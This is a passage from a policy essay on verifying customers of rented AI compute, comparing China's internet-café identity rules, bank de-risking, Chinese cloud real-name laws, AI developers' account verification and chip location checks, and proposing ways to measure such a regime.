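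Internet cafés had at least one cost that was closer to fixed. A franchise company in Liaoning told the US Consulate Shenyang that a café would pay 80,000 yuan for identity-checking, monitoring and filtering software. That is 800 yuan per computer for a café with 100 of them, but 4,000 for one with 20. The 80,000 yuan is also twenty times what Guangzhou's cafés paid to install a card reader, so most of it must have gone on monitoring customers' activity. A regulator that wants small providers to survive should be cautious about adding monitoring to an identity check.

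### Exemptions, graded duties and shared checks

The simplest rule gives every provider the same duty. The 2024 cloud proposal took this approach, although it let each provider suit its programme to its size and risks. A uniform duty leaves no exempt companies for a bad customer to seek out, but it also makes a company with 114 chips write and maintain a formal programme in case one of its customers is dangerous.

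Exempting small providers would remove that burden. The obvious cutoff for the exemption is the November rule's threshold, since a provider with less computing power than that can't exceed it. But a customer could split its work among several exempt providers. An operator could also divide itself into several companies, each below the cutoff, so eligibility should depend on the total number of chips under one ultimate parent.

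Regulators could instead base the duty on the size of each order. A customer who wants one chip for a weekend might need only a payment card, while a customer who wants 900 would need a full ownership search. If the search cost $5,000, it would add about 0.03 percent to the $15.8 million price of renting those 900 chips for a year. Most of the cost of checks would then fall on contracts large enough to cover it easily, whoever the provider is.

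China planned something like this for café inspections in 2015. The trade association would rate cafés, and officials would check them according to their ratings. The plan sensibly admitted only licensed cafés with clean records, but China Daily reports that the ratings covered sanitation, rubbish and the percentage of oxygen in the air. Grading only helps if the grades measure the right risk, and these criteria don't show whether a clerk checks identity cards.

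Small providers could also share a verification service. If it cost $5 million a year and 100 providers split the bill equally, each would pay $50,000, or 2.5 percent of the revenue of a provider that earns $2 million a year. The service would need to investigate each customer only once.

Banks have had mixed results with sharing the work of customer checks. Swift, the bank messaging network, runs a registry through which thousands of banks exchange standard information about one another. Six large Nordic banks set up a joint company in 2019 to check business customers, but decided to close it a few years later.

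A shared service also needs a clear rule about who is liable for its mistakes. A provider that remains fully liable may repeat every check and save nothing, but if only the service is liable, the provider has no reason to share what it knows, such as the fact that it receives invoices from Shenzhen. One sensible rule would make the service liable for the search and the provider liable for passing on what it knows. China's franchise cafés had no such division of liability, and many of the chains existed only on paper.

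Graded duties combined with a shared service look better than a blanket exemption for most compute providers. For marketplaces, the company that runs the website should check customers, because it handles every order and a person renting out eight gaming cards can't investigate a holding company.

### Banks that refused small customers

A large provider may find it cheaper to refuse a small customer than to check one. Banks have done this so often under KYC rules that regulators have a name for it, "de-risking". In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, through which many Somalis abroad sent money to their families. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order to keep its account, but most small companies can't afford to sue a bank.

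GAO estimated that 80 percent of banks along the US border with Mexico had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risk. Some of those customers may well have been criminals, but banks can close an account without proving wrongdoing, so the figure doesn't show how many were innocent.

The same arithmetic applies to compute. A provider with a 20 percent profit margin earns $400 a year from a customer who spends $2,000. A $500 ownership review turns that into a loss, even before counting the risk of a fine. A research group in Pakistan, or a Malaysian start-up with one Chinese founder, might lose its account without having done anything wrong.

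Those customers would still need chips, and some would go to a marketplace that accepts cryptocurrency and doesn't require a name. The provider that turned them away would look safer, but the authorities would lose track of them. The Financial Action Task Force responded to de-risking in 2014 by stating that its standards call for judging customers case by case rather than dropping whole groups. A compute rule could go further and make large providers report how many customers they refuse, by country and order size, so regulators would notice if providers were turning away a whole group.

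### The case for a few large providers

There is still a good argument for letting small providers disappear. BIS had only 25 officials abroad in 2026, and they could get to know 20 companies far better than 2,000. Large companies can afford lawyers and specialist investigators, and they have more to lose. China's experience with internet cafés partly supports this argument. The US Consulate Shenyang reports that two state-owned companies, China Unicom and Tie Tong, had to close thousands of franchised cafés in 2006. Independent cafés were more profitable because they could more easily ignore the rules.

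But their advantage came from weak enforcement, and Liaoning later put the same software in independent and chain cafés. Removing small companies also removes competitors that often undercut the large clouds on price. Without those competitors, an AI developer refused by the three companies that hold over 60 percent of the market could have few other places to rent compute, and all three have a stake in models that may compete with the developer's own. Chen, the Anhui café owner, suspected that the chain policy similarly served companies with government connections. He had no proof, but the ministry gave most of the first ten national licences to state-owned companies or their subsidiaries.

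Large providers are also harder to punish. BIS could put Megaspeed on the Entity List without much effect on anyone else, but cutting off Microsoft's chip supply would disrupt hospitals, banks and much of the US government. A regulator that relies on a few large providers therefore needs penalties it could use against them, such as fines proportional to revenue or a ban on taking new customers from certain countries.

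## Judging the results and choosing where to check identity

By 2012 China had been licensing and inspecting internet cafés for ten years. Officials could say how many cafés they had visited and closed, but those figures measure enforcement effort. Judging the results requires separate evidence for each of the government's aims, which were safer cafés, fewer minors in them, less crime and tighter control of what people read online.

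### Fires, minors, crime and content

The rules had their most direct effect on fire safety. Decree 363 banned the locked exits and barred windows found at Lanjisu. Unlicensed cafés, where these hazards were common, also became a much smaller part of the trade, so deaths in café fires probably fell. The ministry's totals can't confirm this because they count visits, cases and closures, not deaths. A proper test would compare fire deaths per café before and after 2002.

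Even good fire records might not show whether the rules worked, because disasters like Lanjisu are rare. If one would happen every five years on average without any rules, there would still be a 37 percent chance of five years passing without one, so such a gap would be weak evidence that the rules worked. Anyone regulating compute to prevent a rare catastrophe has the same problem and needs to measure something that happens more often, such as providers failing to identify who owns a customer.

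The ban on minors did not keep all of them out, as Jiangxi's decision to install face recognition in 2016 shows. It is also uncertain how much the ban helped those it did keep out. *Only a Third Place?* (Wang, 2026) draws on more than thirty studies of internet cafés, some of which argue that officials and the press helped justify stricter supervision by portraying Chinese cafés as places of addiction and crime. Teenagers turned away from a café could also play on a phone. In 2021 the government limited minors to about three hours of online games on any device in a normal week, which suggests that it did not think the café ban had solved the problem.

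The newspaper stories about fugitives show that café logs sometimes helped the police, but not how many of those people the police would have caught anyway. Crime totals are an even worse guide. Phone scams in Hong Kong roughly tripled after the city began requiring real names for SIM cards, but that is no reason to think registration caused the increase. A fall in crime after the café rules would be equally hard to interpret. A better test would compare cities that tightened their checks at different times. Guangzhou required card readers by mid-2010, for example, so a researcher could compare crimes committed from its cafés with those committed from cafés in similar cities that acted later.

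China kept a great deal of control over online content, but it used several systems at once. Earp cites a 2012 academic review which estimated that nearly 1,400 Chinese platforms deleted 13 percent of posts containing sensitive keywords, many within a day. Those deletions affected people at home as much as people in cafés. The café log added a name to a computer whose user would otherwise have been anonymous. That may have frightened some customers into silence, but this effect is very hard to separate from the effects of the deletions and the blocked websites.

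### Why fewer people went to cafés

The decline of internet cafés may be a poor basis for judging the rules. Earp reports these shares of Chinese internet users from the official survey. They add up to more than 100 percent because many people went online in more than one way.

| How people went online | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet café | 35.7% | 27.9% | 22.4% |
| Mobile phone | 66.2% | 69.3% | 75.5% |

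The second row suggests an explanation for the decline in the first row besides ten years of inspections and the new card readers. DFC Intelligence points out that the decline coincided with faster 3G mobile networks and cheap smartphones, which cost as little as 1,000 yuan ($165). People who could chat and play games on a phone had less reason to pay for an hour in a café, regardless of the identity checks there.

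Cafés' share of internet users also fell partly because many new users came online by other means. DFC Intelligence gives 163 million café users in 2010 and 126 million in 2012. Dividing these figures by the survey shares gives about 457 million internet users in 2010 and 563 million in 2012. If cafés had kept all 163 million of their users, their share would still have fallen to about 29 percent. Growth in the number of internet users explains about half of the 13-point fall, and the loss of 37 million café customers explains the rest.

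The rules may have driven away some of those 37 million. In mid-2010, about 320 million of China's 800 million mobile phone users had not registered their names, and someone who disliked swiping a card in a café could go online more anonymously with an unregistered phone. But the rules probably weren't the main cause. According to DFC Intelligence, cafés had 16 million users in 2003. That number grew tenfold over the next seven years, despite permits, identity checks and closures.

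### The check follows users to their phones

The state soon extended identity checks to phones. From 1 September 2010, anyone buying a new SIM card had to show identification. Many newsstands and corner shops had to stop selling cards until they had the registration procedures and training. Registering existing users took much longer. By early 2014, about 82 percent of phone users had registered, and the government announced full registration only after phone companies had re-registered 120 million people in 2016.

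In December 2012, a decision by China's legislature extended identity checks to internet access and to services that let people publish online. Provisions issued in 2015 covered blogs, microblogs, forums, comments and instant messaging. Users could still choose a nickname, but the company had to know their real identity. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law, passed in 2016 and in force from June 2017, put this duty into a national statute.

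Companies could not always comply at first. Earp writes that Sina, which ran the microblog service Weibo, admitted it could not yet register all its users' real names. Phone registration made compliance much easier. In 2017 the search company Baidu began requiring users to verify a mobile number. Baidu did not have to see the owner's identity card because a phone company had already checked it.

This was much cheaper than having a clerk check an ID card at every visit, but a one-time check goes out of date when someone sells or lends the SIM card. Fraudsters bought SIM cards from "virtual operators", companies that resell capacity on other companies' networks and were often lax about registration. Cloud accounts have the same weakness, because a provider that checks a customer only when it opens an account won't notice when somebody else starts using it.

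### What Chinese cloud companies must check

Chinese law already requires cloud companies to identify their customers, a duty that developed in two stages. This requirement is the closest existing example of the internet café approach applied to rented compute.

Although Article 24 did not mention cloud services, regulators applied it to them, as Jones Day's *China's New Cybersecurity Law Brings Enforcement Crackdown* (2017) reports. In September 2017 the communications regulator in Guangdong province found that Alibaba Cloud, China's largest cloud provider, had given users network access without requiring their true identities. It ordered the company to correct this but did not fine it. In the same round of enforcement, a small internet phone company in Shenzhen had to pay 50,000 yuan for a similar failure and close its website until it had fixed the problem.

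According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the law as amended in October 2025, the duty is now in Article 26 and still doesn't name cloud services. Article 23 requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, three times the minimum for cafés. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the date the amendments took effect.

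The National People's Congress' *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) removed the doubt about cloud companies. Article 21 lists "cloud services" and server hosting among the services that a company may not provide to users who withhold their real identity. The law has been in force since December 2022. For a serious violation, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $735,000) and lose its permit, and the staff responsible can each be fined up to 200,000 yuan. A café could be fined at most 15,000 yuan for skipping the check. But $735,000 is less than 5 percent of the $15.8 million that a customer would pay to rent 900 H100s for a year, so a large provider would probably worry more about losing its permit than about the fine.

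According to Alibaba Cloud's *Identity verification overview*, customers of its Chinese site must verify an account before they can buy anything. Individuals can then buy a limited range of products, while companies and other organisations can buy all of them. One identity card can be used to verify up to six accounts, and one company can verify up to ten. Alibaba Cloud, China's largest cloud provider, refuses to verify children under 14, so a 15-year-old can open an account there despite being too young to legally enter an internet café.

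Foreign companies operating in China have to do the same. Microsoft tells business customers of its Chinese cloud that they need a state-registered business licence to pass the check. Customers outside mainland China must also verify their identity to use Huawei Cloud services located there.

Whether a customer must verify their identity depends mostly on where the server is. Alibaba Cloud's *Individual identity verification*, written for its international site, explains that foreign customers must complete the check to use servers in mainland China. Staff take about three business days to review a passport or driver's licence. But the company also suggests renting servers in Hong Kong as a way to serve mainland users without any check. In July 2025, Huawei Cloud's *Notice on Real-Name Authentication for Chinese Mainland Website Users* closed a small part of this gap by extending the check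 to customers of its mainland site who buy its video service in regions outside the mainland. A US rule that covered only data centres in the United States would have the same gap.

China's check is fairly shallow for the problem that worries the US government. Article 15 of the fraud law requires banks to identify a customer's beneficial owners, but Article 21 requires cloud companies to establish only a customer's "real identity". The Singapore software firm with a parent in Shenzhen could pass with its own registration papers. Article 21 also doesn't require a cloud company to ask what the customer will compute or how many chips it needs. Lawmakers were mainly thinking about fraud, which may need only a single cheap server.

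Article 25 requires cloud companies to watch for customers who use their servers for fraud, because an identity check does not stop a customer from committing it. Inside Telecom's *China tells Alibaba, Baidu cloud units to prevent telecoms fraud* reports that two ministries summoned both companies' cloud businesses over the large number of fraudulent websites on their platforms. The article does not include the most useful figure, which is how many of those websites belonged to customers with verified identities.

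The fraud law also deals with some problems that the café rules handled badly. Article 31 bans people from lending or selling accounts and from helping someone else pass a real-name check, as Guo did with his Obama card. Under Article 32, a company that restricts a suspicious account must give its reasons, explain how to appeal, and lift the restriction immediately if the appeal succeeds. This right to appeal covers restrictions on existing accounts, but doesn't clearly extend to people whom a company refuses to give an account.

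The government wants to go further. In January, the police ministry published a draft law that would ban tools that switch a user's internet address to get around registration checks, and would let the police fine people up to 200,000 yuan for evading real-name registration (Nie 2026, *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*). The draft covers cloud computing, among other activities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Business registration requirement in Law on the Prevention and Control of Cybercrime*. NPC Observer still lists the law as not enacted, and Nie expects it to pass by late 2027.

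### Checks on AI developers' accounts

Most people who use AI do so through an account with a developer, which runs the finished model for them, rather than by renting chips. Some developers now check their users' identities.

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025 and gave those that passed access to more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The current system, described in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, applies only to certain products and models. A business may have to provide its legal name, address, tax or registration number, official documents and a description of what it does. An individual needs a physical government identity document and perhaps a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, whereas Alibaba Cloud allows six accounts. The lower limit makes it harder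 to collect verified accounts and lend them out.

OpenAI asks for more from people who want help with sensitive security work, such as looking for flaws in software. Its models refuse fewer requests from members of its Daybreak programme. Individual members must pass an identity check and sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device whose secret code nobody can copy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave 1 September 2026 as the deadline for getting a key, but OpenAI later extended it to 1 October for existing users. Members can still lend the key to a friend, as café customers could lend an identity card, but they can't use it themselves until they get it back.

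The checks become stricter as the models become more capable. The basic tier of Daybreak covers two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. Getting fewer refusals from Astra, a stronger model, requires the higher tier. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, an organisation needs separate approval and must connect from an approved internet address.

Anthropic requires identity checks for "a few use cases", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It asks individuals for a photo identity document and sometimes a selfie, and organisations for a legal name, address and registration number as well. A separate company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic looks at them only when it needs to, for example to consider an appeal. The data could still leak, but a hacker who broke into Anthropic's own systems would not find a store of identity documents. Cloud companies can mishandle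 customer data too. Feng, in *Alibaba Cloud data leak ‘violated Cybersecurity Law’ in 2019 and must rectify*, reports that a Chinese regulator found that Alibaba Cloud had disclosed user information without consent.

American developers introduced these checks voluntarily and can change them at any time. In November 2025, China's government required AI companies to register users with a phone number or national identity card. A chatbot account there may therefore depend on the identity check a phone shop made when it sold the SIM card.

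A developer can see much more of what a customer does than a compute provider can, because requests and answers pass through the developer's systems. It can refuse a dangerous request and still answer the customer's others. But it can't check anyone who downloads a model and runs it on rented chips, or a company that trains its own. Neither OpenAI's list of documents nor Anthropic's includes the ultimate parent company, so the Singapore firm might well pass these checks too.

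### Checking where a chip is

A third possibility is to check the chip itself. A computer in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the computer measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

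maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so a quick response is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as its key is still secret. A slow response proves very little, because a delay of 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Johor with a bad connection.

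In December 2025, Nvidia described optional software that data-centre operators can install to monitor their chips, including their location. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled AI chips within six months of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had moved a chip without permission or tampered with it. The bill still appears to be pending.

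Some buyers are suspicious of such features. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. The company has also argued that building a remote off switch into chips would give hackers something to attack. A location check is much narrower than an off switch, but the buyer still has to trust that the software does nothing else.

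Location checks might have made the Indonesian police raid on Megaspeed's empty racks unnecessary. But like an inspector's visit, they would do almost nothing about remote access, because a company in Shenzhen can rent and use chips in Malaysia without moving them.

Employees are more likely to know about that kind of customer. A salesperson who has met the real customer may know more than could be learned from a chip. Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report export violations a share of the resulting fines.

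| Where to check | What it can show | What it misses | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute provider | Who signed the contract, how many chips they use and for how long | The customer's own users, its purpose, and chips it rents elsewhere | Identity check required in China. In the US, an unfinished proposal, and due diligence under the November rule |
| AI developer's account | Who holds the account and what they ask the model to do | Anyone running a model on their own or rented chips | Voluntary at OpenAI and Anthropic, for some services |
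| Chip | Roughly where the chip is | Who is using it and for what | Optional software, and a bill in Congress |

### Renting chips and using a finished model

Customers who rent raw chips can run any program on them, including a model with its safeguards removed. The provider can't judge each computation, so it has to decide beforehand whether the customer should have that much power. This requires a slow and fairly expensive check of who owns the customer.

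A developer with millions of users can't do that for each of them, and mostly doesn't need to. Someone who pays $20 a month to draft emails poses little risk, whoever they are. If the same person asks for help breaking into a power station, the developer can refuse without checking their passport. An identity check becomes worthwhile when the developer wants to offer something that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, as OpenAI does with Daybreak.

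Either check would work badly on the other group. A compute provider would learn nothing about the parent company in Shenzhen from a photo of an engineer's passport. An ownership search on a student would only cause delay, because a student has no owners to find.

The Malaysian example calls for both kinds of check. The cloud company or its reseller should find out who owns the software firm. The firm should then decide which of its 50,000 app users to identify, based on what the app lets them do.

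### Measuring whether a compute regime works

Regulators could avoid some of the uncertainty about the café rules by deciding at the start what they will measure.

A good first measure is the share of large-scale compute with a verified owner:

computing power rented to customers whose ultimate parent an independent search has confirmed ÷ all advanced computing power available for rent

The total number of rental chips should come from sales records, because providers outside the regime won't report theirs. Suppose sales records show that suppliers delivered a million H100s for rental, while providers covered by the rules report 800,000 and have verified the owners behind 720,000 of them. Those providers have verified 90 percent of the chips they report, but only 72 percent of the chips delivered. The 200,000 unreported chips may be idle, smuggled, or in the hands of companies that don't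 report.

Audits can then show how often the checks fail, if auditors choose accounts at random. China's café inspections were a poor measure of failure rates because inspectors did not choose cafés at random. Auditors of compute also have to decide which group of accounts to sample. In the earlier example, listed companies secretly controlled 100 of a provider's million customers, including 50 of its 2,000 largest. A random audit of 200 accounts from all million customers would almost certainly find none of them. If auditors instead sampled 200 of the largest 2,000 at random, they would find about five, provided that they could trace the owners.

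Small samples still give only rough estimates. If auditors find four violations among 200 accounts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1 to 5 percent, so finding six the next year would not show that violations had become more common.

A shell company that fooled the provider may also fool auditors. Test purchases avoid this problem because the tester already knows the buyer's true identity. A regulator could set up a Singapore firm with a hidden parent, try to rent 900 chips from 50 providers, and count how many discover the parent. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman similarly posed as possible customers in more than 7,000 emails to businesses that set up shell companies. Nearly half of the businesses that replied did not ask for proper identification. Chinese officials could have tested cafés just as easily by sending in 16-year-old volunteers.

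Time to detection matters because a provider that takes four months to notice a 90-day training run has missed the chance to stop it. Regulators should record when a violation began, when somebody noticed it and when the government acted. BIS, for example, listed Megaspeed long after officials had first noticed a problem. The average time to detection can mislead because it leaves out violations that nobody has found, and it rises when investigators uncover an old case, even though finding it is an improvement.

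Regulators should also measure wrongful refusals, or providers could do well in audits by turning away anyone whose identity is hard to verify. Counting successful appeals would miss many of these refusals, because many customers will give up. An independent reviewer could re-examine a random sample of refusals each year. Outsiders can't currently do this for AI developers. OpenAI will not manually override a failed check or give details of a particular decision. It has also admitted that a technical error in its verification process led it to remove some people's access to Daybreak, but it didn't give the number in its notice.

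Finally, regulators need to know whether customers are moving to suppliers that the rules do not cover, and prices could help show this. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour from a provider that checks its customers and $3 from an equally good one that doesn't, some people are paying an extra dollar an hour to avoid the check. The price of borrowed or stolen cloud accounts would be another sign. The black-market price of café permits in Shanghai was a similar sign during the 2007 freeze.

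All of these measures need a baseline, and BIS has little time to collect one before the February licence deadline. It should ask data centres now how much they were supplying to listed companies before the rule took effect. If Chinese companies rent fewer chips abroad in 2027, the cause may be the rule, better Chinese chips or a fall in AI spending. Internet cafés similarly lost customers to phones while inspectors were trying to control them.

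One way to tell these explanations apart is to look at data centres near the threshold. A general fall in demand should affect data centres of every size. If many suddenly supply listed companies with slightly less than 12 million TPP and hardly any supply slightly more, operators are rearranging their business to stay below the limit.
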